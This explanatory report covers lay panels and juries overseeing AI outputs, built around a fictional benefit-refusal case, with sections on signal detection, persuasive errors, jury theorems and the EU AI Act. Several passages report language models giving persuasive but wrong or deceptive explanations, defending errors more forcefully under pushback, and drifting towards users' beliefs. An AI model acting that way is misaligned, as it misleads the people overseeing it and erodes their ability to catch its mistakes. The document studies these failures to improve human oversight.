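# AI Explanations for Panels, Juries and Citizens' Assemblies of Non-Experts

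## What is group oversight of AI by non-experts?

In group oversight of AI by non-experts, several people without specialist knowledge decide together whether to accept an AI system's output. Trial juries and citizens' assemblies already do something similar with the testimony of human experts. The practice is new for AI, and the relevant research comes from psychology, law, human-computer interaction and AI safety, whose terminology sometimes differs.

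Suppose a public authority uses an AI system to assess claims for unemployment benefit. The system recommends refusing a woman's claim because the rules require 26 weeks of insured work in the past year and her payroll record shows 24. It reports 95% confidence. Seven members of the public, none of whom knows benefit law, read the file and the system's explanation and must accept or reject the recommendation. The recommendation is wrong because the system left out her three weeks of sick pay, which the rules count as insured work.

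The claimant, the rules and the seven readers are fictional, but this kind of system is real. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance on the EU's AI Act gives the example of a high-risk system that analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a single case handler.

The seven people form a *panel*, a small group who together decide whether to accept an AI output. They are *non-experts* because they lack the specialist knowledge to check the answer directly. Even a retired surgeon would be a non-expert here. The *explanation* is everything the system offers in support of its answer, including both the 95% and the week count. *Overreliance* means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, as the panel would if it accepted the refusal. The term refers to the outcome rather than the panel's attitude, so a panel that blindly trusts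 a correct recommendation has been lucky but has not overrelied.

A *persuasive error* is a mistake that comes with an explanation good enough to convince most people who read it on their own. The missing sick pay may well be one, since the arithmetic is correct and the cited rule exists. Persuasive errors are hard to catch for any panel that only counts votes, because if the explanation convinces most members separately, the majority will usually accept the mistake.

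*Voting* combines judgements that people made without discussion. Suppose five of the seven accept the refusal and two reject it, one of them because she once claimed benefit after an illness and remembers that sick pay counted. Under majority voting, the refusal stands and nobody hears her reason. *Discussion* is an exchange of reasons among panel members before a final judgement. It lets her tell the others about sick pay, but it also lets the five who accepted the refusal talk her out of her objection. A separate remedy is to improve the explanation, for instance by having the system list every week it excluded and why. This changes what each person reads but not how the panel decides.

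Writers on the subject often conflate voting and discussion. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024), a review of how AI might help groups think, distinguishes the "wisdom of crowds", which pools independent judgements with minimal interaction, from collective intelligence, which comes from people who collaborate and adapt to one another. For simplicity, it then uses the second term for both. This is harmless in a broad review, but it is a problem when asking whether voting or discussion would have saved the claimant's benefit.

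An official who knew the rules could have found this mistake in minutes. But as AI systems take on harder work, specialists increasingly face answers they cannot check unaided, just like the seven lay people. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems in such cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. According to AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the idea is to reduce hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. Another AI might assist the judge, or two AIs might debate each other. Asking people whether they approve is not enough because, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), "human approval does not indicate correctness" on tasks that are hard to supervise.

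### Three tasks for a group

The seven people have to catch a factual error in one output. Whether the claimant has enough weeks under the rules does not depend on what the panel thinks.

The authority could instead ask them whether it should use such a system for benefit claims. That depends on accuracy, but also on cost, fairness, people's wish to have a human hear their case, and who bears the consequences of mistakes. Citizens' juries on AI often consider questions like this. An observer can assess whether such a jury heard balanced evidence or whether its reasons are consistent, but can't score its answer for accuracy because there is no answer key.

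A group can also supply judgements for training a model. Developers show people the model's outputs, collect their preferences, and adjust the model towards them. If the seven rated hundreds of benefit recommendations for this purpose, an overlooked error would affect more than one person, because the next version of the system would learn that leaving out sick pay earns approval. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) describes known distortions in how people evaluate options: an irrelevant alternative shifts their preferences, an initial number skews their estimates, and they stop searching once they find something good enough. The paper argues that the same distortions contaminate the feedback used to train commercial AI systems.

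Accuracy is meaningful only for the first and third tasks, so a finding about how many errors panels catch would give a government little help in deciding whether to let a panel decide on adopting the system. For training judgements, accuracy depends on an assumption stated in AISI's agenda, that outputs have a quality someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it at the time. This assumption is safe for a week count but much less safe for the tone of the refusal letter, where ratings may reflect only taste.

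### What counts as success

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They describe three increasingly demanding ways for it to be effective. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts sound ones well enough that human and AI together outperform either alone. Under this framework, an organisation must also decide whether overseers work alone or in teams.

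A panel that aims at synergy needs two scores, the share of wrong outputs it rejects and the share of right outputs it accepts. Either score alone is trivial to maximise; for example, a panel could reject every wrong output by rejecting all outputs.

To see how the two scores work together, suppose the authority gives a single reader and two panels the same 200 old recommendations, 100 wrong and 100 right.

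| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Right outputs accepted (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 200) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reader | 50 | 90 | 140 | 1.28 |
| Stricter panel | 80 | 67 | 147 | 1.28 |
| More discerning panel | 80 | 90 | 170 | 2.12 |

The stricter panel catches 30 more errors than the single reader and makes more correct decisions overall, but it also rejects 23 more sound recommendations. The last column shows that it is no better at telling sound recommendations from unsound ones.

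That column comes from signal detection theory, a standard way of separating skill from suspicion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

where z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share lies. For the single reader this gives z(0.50) − z(0.10) = 0 + 1.28 = 1.28. For the stricter panel it gives z(0.80) − z(0.33) = 0.84 + 0.44, which is 1.28 again. A second quantity, the criterion c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. It falls from 0.64 for the reader to −0.20 for the stricter panel, and a lower value here means a greater readiness to reject. (The sign depends on convention. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), where the response of interest is taking the AI's advice, a negative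 value means a readiness to accept.)

On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the single reader could therefore have matched the stricter panel just by being more suspicious. The panel's small lead in correct decisions also depends on half the recommendations being wrong. If only 100 in every 1,000 were wrong, the single reader would decide 860 cases correctly and the stricter panel 683. The panel would look far less accurate even though its skill had not changed.

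Strictness can still be right, because the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula. The threshold is the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones, multiplied by the stakes on a right output (the value of accepting it plus the harm of rejecting it) and divided by the stakes on a wrong one (the value of catching it plus the harm of missing it). With nine right recommendations for every wrong one and equal stakes, the threshold is 9, so the panel should reject only when what it sees is at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one. If the stakes on a wrong refusal are nine times as high, the threshold drops to 1. But how strict to be is a policy choice, and an authority that wants more refusals reviewed can instruct one official to be stricter,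 without convening seven people.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that more detailed explanations made some AI overseers stricter, so that they rejected more correct recommendations. Five language models judged 19 restaurant recommendations, each in a correct version and in a version that broke one of the user's requirements. The models always saw the evidence of the violation, but the explanation of how the recommendation was made ranged from none at all to a step-by-step record of claimed checks. Across 4,551 judgements, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. In the most susceptible model, however, the share of correct recommendations wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the explanation grew more detailed. Two of the five models barely changed. A study that counted only the errors caught would have missed this problem, though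 human panels may react to detail differently.

Research on people has the same gap. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that evaluations of AI assistance tend to report accuracy and agreement with the AI, and that neither measure shows whether a design has changed the user's threshold for accepting evidence.

### From one reader to many

Explainable AI, the field that develops explanations of AI outputs, began with a technical concern that nobody could follow how some models worked. Researchers built several kinds of explanation. For the benefit claim, a feature-importance explanation would show that the number of weeks weighed most heavily, an example-based one would show similar past claims, and a counterfactual one would show that the claim would have succeeded with two more weeks. Decision-makers often assumed these tools were meant for data scientists and engineers, and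 lost interest. Researchers therefore turned their attention to the reader. They added information from the reader's own field and tried "cognitive forcing", interface features that push people to think before they accept a suggestion. They judged the results by clarity, relevance and user satisfaction, all of which one participant can report alone.

Naiseh, Webb and colleagues, in *XAI for Group-AI Interaction* (2024), criticise much of the research for studying one person using one system, when in practice boards, committees and professional teams often decide together. They call for work on many people using one system and name four difficulties. Members differ in knowledge, influence and attitude to AI, so one explanation may not serve them all. Groups can amplify biases when members suppress doubts to keep the peace, or give everyone's opinion equal weight even though one of them knows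 more. An explanation that contradicts some members can damage trust within the group as well as trust in the system. Evaluation has to cover whether each member understood the explanation, how it spreads through the group and how members settle their conflicts.

The second difficulty is the most likely to hurt the benefit claimant. The woman who remembers the sick-pay rule knows something the other six do not, but the panel may give her view no more weight than anyone else's. Naiseh and colleagues suggest that systems present several explanations and highlight uncertainty, and that groups appoint a devil's advocate. Their short conference paper draws on existing literature and reports no experiment, so these ideas still need testing. They also had mainly professional groups in mind, whose members have expertise that a lay panel may lack.

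### A two-person rule in EU law

European law already contains a small example of group oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems and requires overseers to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI output. Its fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of the two may be the system's operator. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya justifies the rule by the significant consequences of an incorrect match. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum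 where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

When two people check a match separately and either can block action, they are in effect voting under a unanimity rule. Suppose each checker alone would reject 50 of 100 wrong matches and accept 90 of 100 right ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would reject 75 of the wrong matches and accept 81 of the right ones. If the same lookalike fooled both of them, the second checker would add very little.

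The rule will not apply to this class of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the 2026 amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex) and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Systems already in use before the starting date mostly come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The two-person rule covers only biometric identification, so it would not help the benefit claimant in any case, and a lay panel would not satisfy it.

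### The case for studying the supervisors

In May 2026, *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at AISI and elsewhere, argued that work of this kind deserves far more attention. Human judgements enter at every stage of making AI systems behave as people want, from curating training data to overseeing systems at work. Yet the cognitive and social properties of those judgements, the researchers write, "remain strikingly under-examined". They propose a research programme on five weaknesses of human supervisors: their judgements are biased and shift with context; their values differ and are open to dispute; they can attend to only so much output; they are poor at working out what would have happened otherwise; and they cannot verify work beyond their own expertise.

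A panel might ease some of these problems more than others. Seven readers can give a file more attention than one, and are more likely to include someone who knows about sick pay. But having seven readers doesn't help if a confident "95%" sways them all in the same direction. AISI's research agenda lists as open the practical questions of whether it helps to pool several people's judgements, to weight each judgement by its author's reported confidence, or to let people discuss before they rate.

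## How do convincing but wrong explanations mislead one reader?

Whether seven readers do better than one depends first on how well one reader does. One person reading the benefit file alone could catch the mistake by opening the payroll record, noticing three weeks of sick pay, and looking up whether the rules count those weeks as insured work. That might take twenty minutes, while the system's explanation takes ten seconds to read and contains a rule, a number and a correct subtraction.

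That difference in effort is enough to produce overreliance. Checking an answer takes work, and the reader can't know in advance whether it will reveal a problem. A fluent explanation looks like the result of checking, so the reader can easily feel that someone has already done the work. The reader then agrees more often with both right and wrong answers, because a wrong answer can come with as convincing a reason as a right one.

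In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied people doing three sets of tasks with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not increase that gain, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

It matters that the AI was about as accurate as people, because earlier studies had found that explanations helped only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy. If an AI is right 90% of the time and its reader 70%, even an explanation with no useful information would appear to help if it persuaded the reader to agree more often.

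### Persuading the reader or making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that overreliance is not an inevitable flaw of human thinking, because people choose whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the drawbacks and benefits of doing the task against those of relying on the AI. They tested this by asking participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Across five studies with 731 participants, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all changed how much people over-relied. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions, and those that failed to do so in earlier research may not have made the AI's answers any easier to check.

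A simplified version of the idea fits on one line. A reader checks when

p × s > c

where p is the reader's own estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, s is what catching a mistake is worth to them, and c is the cost of checking. (This assumes that a check always finds the mistake.) Suppose a reader would give an hour of her time to prevent a wrongful refusal. If she takes the system's 95% at face value, p is 0.05 and a check is worth three minutes to her. It costs twenty, so she skips it. She would check if she thought the system was wrong 40% of the time, because the check would then be worth 24 minutes. She would also check if the explanation listed every excluded week and so cut the job to two minutes.

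An explanation can therefore change behaviour in two ways. It can make checking easier by lowering c, the effort that checking takes. It can also persuade the reader by lowering p, the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong. If it lowers p as much for wrong answers as for right ones, the only effect is that the reader checks less.

Experiments by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch in 2026, which SmarterArticles describes in detail, had mixed results. In one, 27 people tried to pick the shape that completes a visual pattern. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation of it. Seeing the answer barely changed their confidence, even though it made them more accurate. Their confidence rose after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy.

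In a further experiment, 100 people worked on the same kind of puzzle. Those who read a language model's written rationale recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw only a probability that the answer was right recovered from 37.5%. These figures are widely cited, but each group had only twenty people and the differences in recovery fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

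Eighty people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. They scored 72.5% with the language model's explanation, 55.5% with explanations adapted from human experts, and 48.5% with the answer alone. With the language model's explanation, they also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 35.0% for people who saw a probability.

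The most likely reason is that a logic question and its explanation are both text. If the explanation says the argument confuses correlation with cause, the reader can check the passage. To check a paragraph about a visual pattern, the reader first has to translate it back into shapes, and few people will bother. This is still an interpretation, because the experiments differed in model and explanation style as well as task, but it fits the maze results well.

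The refusal letter would pass this test too easily, because anyone can confirm that 24 is less than 26. The reader needs a simple way to find out what the system left out, and a clear explanation of the 24 weeks doesn't provide one.

### Explanations written by language models

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some got no explanation, while others read one that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

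Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. Explanations increased reliance on the AI, most clearly when they were neutral, but the increase tapered off as the style became extreme, perhaps because readers noticed that the explanations were trying to persuade them. An exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not committed to in advance, suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This happened even though participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which is far more feedback than a benefits panel would get.

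Marusich and colleagues also had newer models write explanations from the same prompts and found no reason in the texts to expect a substantially different pattern, though this is weaker evidence than a replication with people.

Explanations can raise average accuracy and still make errors harder to catch. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. When the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, they lowered it by 4.9. The average effect is

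0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

in favour of explaining. With an AI that was right nine times in ten, and the same two effects, the average gain would be 5.2 points. So as models improve, a study that reports only average accuracy will make explanations look better and better, while each mistake that remains stays just as hard to catch.

Competent students with an appropriate degree of doubt lost the most, doing 12.4 points worse with explanations when the AI erred. Overconfident novices gained 9.9 points overall. If this pattern holds outside medicine, an explanation of a wrong AI answer is most likely to mislead the panel member whose doubts might have protected the claimant. However, medical students know much more about diagnosis than lay people know about benefit law.

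### Screening real proposals

Most of these experiments use puzzles or exam questions, but *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) used real submissions to a competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. The 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals, making 3,002 decisions. One group worked without AI, one saw a language model's recommendation alone, and one saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were non-experts from the wider community, so the sample is closer to a lay panel than most.

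Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. The AI's rationale increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did. Persuasive wording and consistency across the judging criteria drove the agreement, which suggests that evaluators used a coherent story as a shortcut.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in a newer version of the paper, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. In the 2025 version, evaluators given either kind of recommendation did better than unaided evaluators. The explanations "substantially" increased false negatives, which are proposals that evaluators rejected but an independent expert panel wanted to advance. They also suppressed what the researchers call productive overrides, in which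 a person correctly goes against a flawed recommendation.

The expert panel's verdict is a judgement, and some of the proposals it liked might have failed. But the lean towards rejection matters for the benefit authority, because its system had recommended a refusal. When a claimant is wrongly refused, as when an inventor is wrongly rejected, nobody sees a later success that would reveal the mistake.

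### Explanations that argue for a wrong answer

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 statements each on a five-point scale from definitely false to definitely true. The statements were either trivia or news headlines. An AI then classified each statement as true or false, sometimes deliberately wrongly, and gave some participants an explanation as well. Participants could change their ratings afterward.

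False explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than a wrong label alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. This may partly be because people who already lean towards the truth have less to change when an honest explanation confirms it. Neither a preference for careful thinking nor distrust of AI reliably protected people.

Readers found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't support the conclusion, and Danry and colleagues recommend teaching logical reasoning as a defence. That training wouldn't have helped the benefit claimant, because the refusal of the claim follows logically from a wrong count of weeks.

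A system can write a convincing but wrong explanation without intending to deceive. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that language models asked to explain wrong answers often reframed the question or presented selected details that favoured the answer. Any system that settles on an answer before writing the justification is in a similar position. The study's human raters agreed poorly with one another, so it is better evidence of which tactics models use than of how well those tactics work.

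Danry and colleagues note that training models on human feedback can also encourage them to give responses that match users' beliefs rather than true ones.

It is also unsafe to rely on asking the system whether it is sure. Walsh, writing for MIT's Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate GPT-4's output while solving a business problem. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model's replies defended the original answer. A reader who gets a better-argued second answer has learned very little about whether the first was true.

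### Showing both sides

If one-sided explanations mislead by leaving things out, an obvious remedy is to have the AI also argue against its answer. This could lower c in the earlier formula, because the reader would no longer have to think of objections before checking them.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on high school graduates, who had some relevant schooling but could not easily solve the problems themselves. They judged answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The five groups had 25 people each. The table shows the results as the two scores a panel needs and as d′, which measures skill at telling right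 outputs from wrong ones.

| What participants saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 61% | 0.19 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 75% | 0.46 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 48% | 65% | 0.32 |
| The model's full reasoning text | 45% | 76% | 0.58 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 68% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full reasoning text told correct answers from incorrect ones as well as those who read the two-sided version, but they were readier to accept an answer. These results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell the difference. People who saw no explanation did worst, barely above guessing, so every kind of explanation carried some information in this setting.

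The two-sided group caught the most errors, but its lead of about 11 percentage points over the one-sided group could be luck, because each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers. Overall accuracy was low in every group, at 54% to 60%, where random guessing would score 50%.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a similar hint using a different method. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could talk to GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time. When the researchers had asked the model the four questions directly, it had answered exactly three correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

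Talking to the model raised the average probability that people put on its guess from 0.53 to 0.81. They answered 71% of the questions correctly, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the guess. Each person faced one wrong guess, and in 72 of these 192 cases they still ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had little to catch. Most of the other participants had got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. Both methods would be less useful with a model whose wrong answers were consistent with each other.

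Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. When the guess was wrong, however, people who had read both were more accurate than people who had not. This finding was also exploratory.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), by contrast, tested a design that withholds any recommendation and offers evidence for people to weigh against their own hypotheses. Decisions did not improve significantly, and participants engaged little with the evidence, so showing people the other side doesn't ensure that they consider it. In the benefit case, a system that overlooked sick pay when it made the recommendation may also overlook it when asked for the best argument against. Full debates between AIs develop the two-sided approach much further than these studies did.

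### The reader against the AI alone

The comparisons so far have mostly been between readers who saw different things. A harsher test is whether having a reader improves on letting the AI decide. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Recchia and colleagues report that it found people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. There were losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating content. When only the studies from 2022 and 2023 were counted, there was no overall effect.

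The average hides two different results. When people were more accurate than the AI on their own, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. A lay panel reviewing answers it can't check will usually be in the second situation, where a reader improves accuracy only by overruling the AI when it is wrong.

People can trust an AI too little as well as too much. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research in which fact-checkers saw an AI's probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, it was usually right, but the fact-checkers sometimes overrode it even at 95%, so they did worse than it would have done alone. Deferring to the AI would have improved their results, but it would also have left the benefit claimant with nothing, so a reader needs some way to tell which 95% ratings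 to trust.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave readers time and internet access to check answers. They paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about twenty minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

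The list didn't help. People who had it got 73% right and people without it 74%, and again they would have done at least as well on average by accepting every answer. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful to a lay person. The 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias* limits its negative results to the simple procedures it tested, and says that they reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly.

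Looking things up did make participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. If four of an answer's five claims are correct, someone who confirms those four comes away more convinced of the conclusion, even though an error in the fifth makes it wrong. On the benefit file, a diligent reader could verify the claimant's name, the 26-week rule and all 24 weeks, and become more confident in the refusal with each check.

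Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, so seeing GPT-4's answers had made almost no difference to the typical score. But the ten scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, whose scores clustered closely around the model's own 75%. Ten people are too few to settle much, but readers who start from the same answer and look for support for it will tend to miss the same mistakes, so adding more of them to a panel may bring little new.

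## When should a panel be more accurate than one person?

The usual argument for asking several people is that they make different mistakes, so a majority can outvote those who are wrong. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, turned this idea into a theorem about groups that choose by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem assumes every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

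If q is each member's chance of being right and n is an odd number of members, then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. For a panel of seven, this comes to

35q⁴(1 − q)³ + 21q⁵(1 − q)² + 7q⁶(1 − q) + q⁷

The four terms are the chances that exactly four, five, six and seven members are right.

Suppose 60% of readers would catch an ordinary error, such as a wrong subtraction. A majority would catch it 71% of the time on a panel of seven, 85% on a panel of 25, and 98% on a panel of 101. If the error is persuasive and only 40% of readers would catch it, those figures fall to 29%, 15% and 2%.

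Majority voting amplifies whichever way most readers already lean. By definition, a reader's chance of catching a persuasive error, q, is below one half, so adding members makes the panel more likely to miss it. This is why nobody can say in general whether panels catch more AI mistakes than individuals do. An authority that tested its panel on ordinary errors would see a clear improvement over a single reader, but the panel could then miss more persuasive errors than a single reader would.

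A panel can also be less accurate than its best member when members differ in ability. Suppose the woman who remembers the sick-pay rule would catch 90% of mistakes like the one in the benefit file, while the other six would each catch 40%. A majority vote of the seven would catch 43%. The authority would catch far more by asking her alone, if it knew who she was.

### How many objections should be enough?

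The authority could send a recommendation for review whenever even one member objects, instead of using majority voting. Seven independent members who each catch 40% of persuasive errors would flag 1 − 0.6⁷, or 97%, of them. But if each member also objects to 20% of correct recommendations, the panel would flag 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%, of those.

The table shows the rules in between. As before, d′ measures skill at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

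| Rule | Persuasive errors flagged | Right outputs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reader | 40% | 20% | 0.59 |
| One objection of seven | 97% | 79% | 1.10 |
| Two objections | 84% | 42% | 1.19 |
| Three objections | 58% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Four objections (majority) | 29% | 3% | 1.28 |

The panel of seven has about twice the single reader's d′ under every voting rule, including majority rule. Majority rule catches few persuasive errors because it requires too many objections. A panel that requires only three does better than the single reader on both scores. So a panel can be useful even when most of its members are fooled, provided they object to persuasive errors more often than to correct outputs. The rates assumed here are close to those that Palod and colleagues found among people who read a one-sided argument. If an explanation were so persuasive that readers objected to the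 error no more often than to a correct answer, no threshold would help.

Choosing a threshold means deciding how much checking to do. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 contain persuasive errors. The one-objection rule flags 97 of the errors along with 711 correct recommendations, so an official has to review 808 files. At twenty minutes each, that takes 269 hours, only a fifth less than reviewing everything. Under the three-objection rule, the official reviews 191 files in 64 hours, but 42 errors get through.

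The second-stage check makes a low threshold tolerable because a false alarm then takes some of the official's time instead of producing a wrong decision. If the official upholds 95% of the correct recommendations that reach her, the one-objection rule overturns about 4% of all correct recommendations, compared with 79% without her. If no available specialist can verify the AI's output, the second stage would need to be something else, such as more time with the original records.

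*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) proposes a different two-stage rule. A person and a machine judge the case independently. If they agree, the decision is final, and if they disagree, a majority vote settles it. This keeps the machine's answer from influencing the person, but it gives up the time that reading a ready-made explanation would save. Also, if both overlook the sick pay, nobody looks at the file again.

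### One explanation, seven readers

All these figures assume that one member's mistake gives no information about whether another is mistaken. Separate rooms and secret ballots don't guarantee this. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish causal independence, where opinions do not affect each other, from probabilistic independence, where one opinion carries no information about another. Jurors who never speak can still lean the same way because sunny weather makes them all feel generous towards the defendant. The weather is then a common cause of their opinions, unlike a private cause such as one juror's bad night's sleep.

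On the benefits panel, the AI's explanation is a common cause of all seven members' judgments. They all read the same 24 weeks, rule and 95%, so if the omission of sick pay misleads one of them, it will probably mislead others. One member's memory of her own claim is a private cause, and private causes like this give the panel some chance of noticing what the explanation left out.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) showed how shared evidence changes Condorcet's theorem. In their model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence they share. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. A unanimous verdict from a thousand jurors who read the same file shows how people interpret the file, but the file may still be misleading.

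For example, suppose 80% of the system's mistakes are ordinary and 20% are persuasive, with the same catch rates of 60% and 40%. One reader would catch 56% of all mistakes, a panel of seven would catch 63%, and a panel of 101 would catch 79%. A panel of 1,001 would catch 80%, and larger panels would hardly do better, because it would already catch nearly every ordinary mistake and miss nearly every persuasive one. Condorcet's formula, applied to the 56% average alone, would predict that 1,001 readers catch over 99.9%.

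If testing had removed most of the ordinary mistakes, so that 70% of the remaining mistakes were persuasive, one reader would catch 46% of what remained, seven would catch 42%, and a very large panel would catch 30%. A panel that is useful for an early version of a system could therefore do worse than a single reader after the system improves.

Treating votes as independent once everyone has read the same explanation is not enough to make the jury theorem apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes are plausibly independent once all their common causes are taken into account, but members must then be right more often than wrong under every combination of those causes, including misleading ones. Members fail this condition when an explanation is persuasive but wrong, and the group cannot overcome the misleading evidence they share.

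Private use of AI creates the same problem even when nobody organises a panel. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI assistance as a new kind of social influence because many people separately consult one authoritative source. Sharing a source isn't always harmful, though. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) explains that a group becomes more accurate if its members' average error falls by more than the diversity of their judgements. A good explanation could reduce individual readers' errors enough to outweigh the loss of diversity.

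*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on diagnosing cancer, found that groups in every condition, even without AI, were less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors had been independent. But participants who had AI help on the first 15 cases and none on the next 15 made fewer errors in common on the later cases than the group without AI, with average common-error scores of 18.4 and 31.9 respectively. They had apparently learned from the AI without all learning the same mistakes. A benefits panel that reads the AI's explanation for every case would not get that period of working without it.

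### How many votes is a panel worth?

A formula from survey sampling gives a rough measure of how much information correlated errors cost a panel:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. Nine members with r = 0.5 have 9/5, or 1.8, effective votes. A hundred members would have 1.98, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/r, which is 2.

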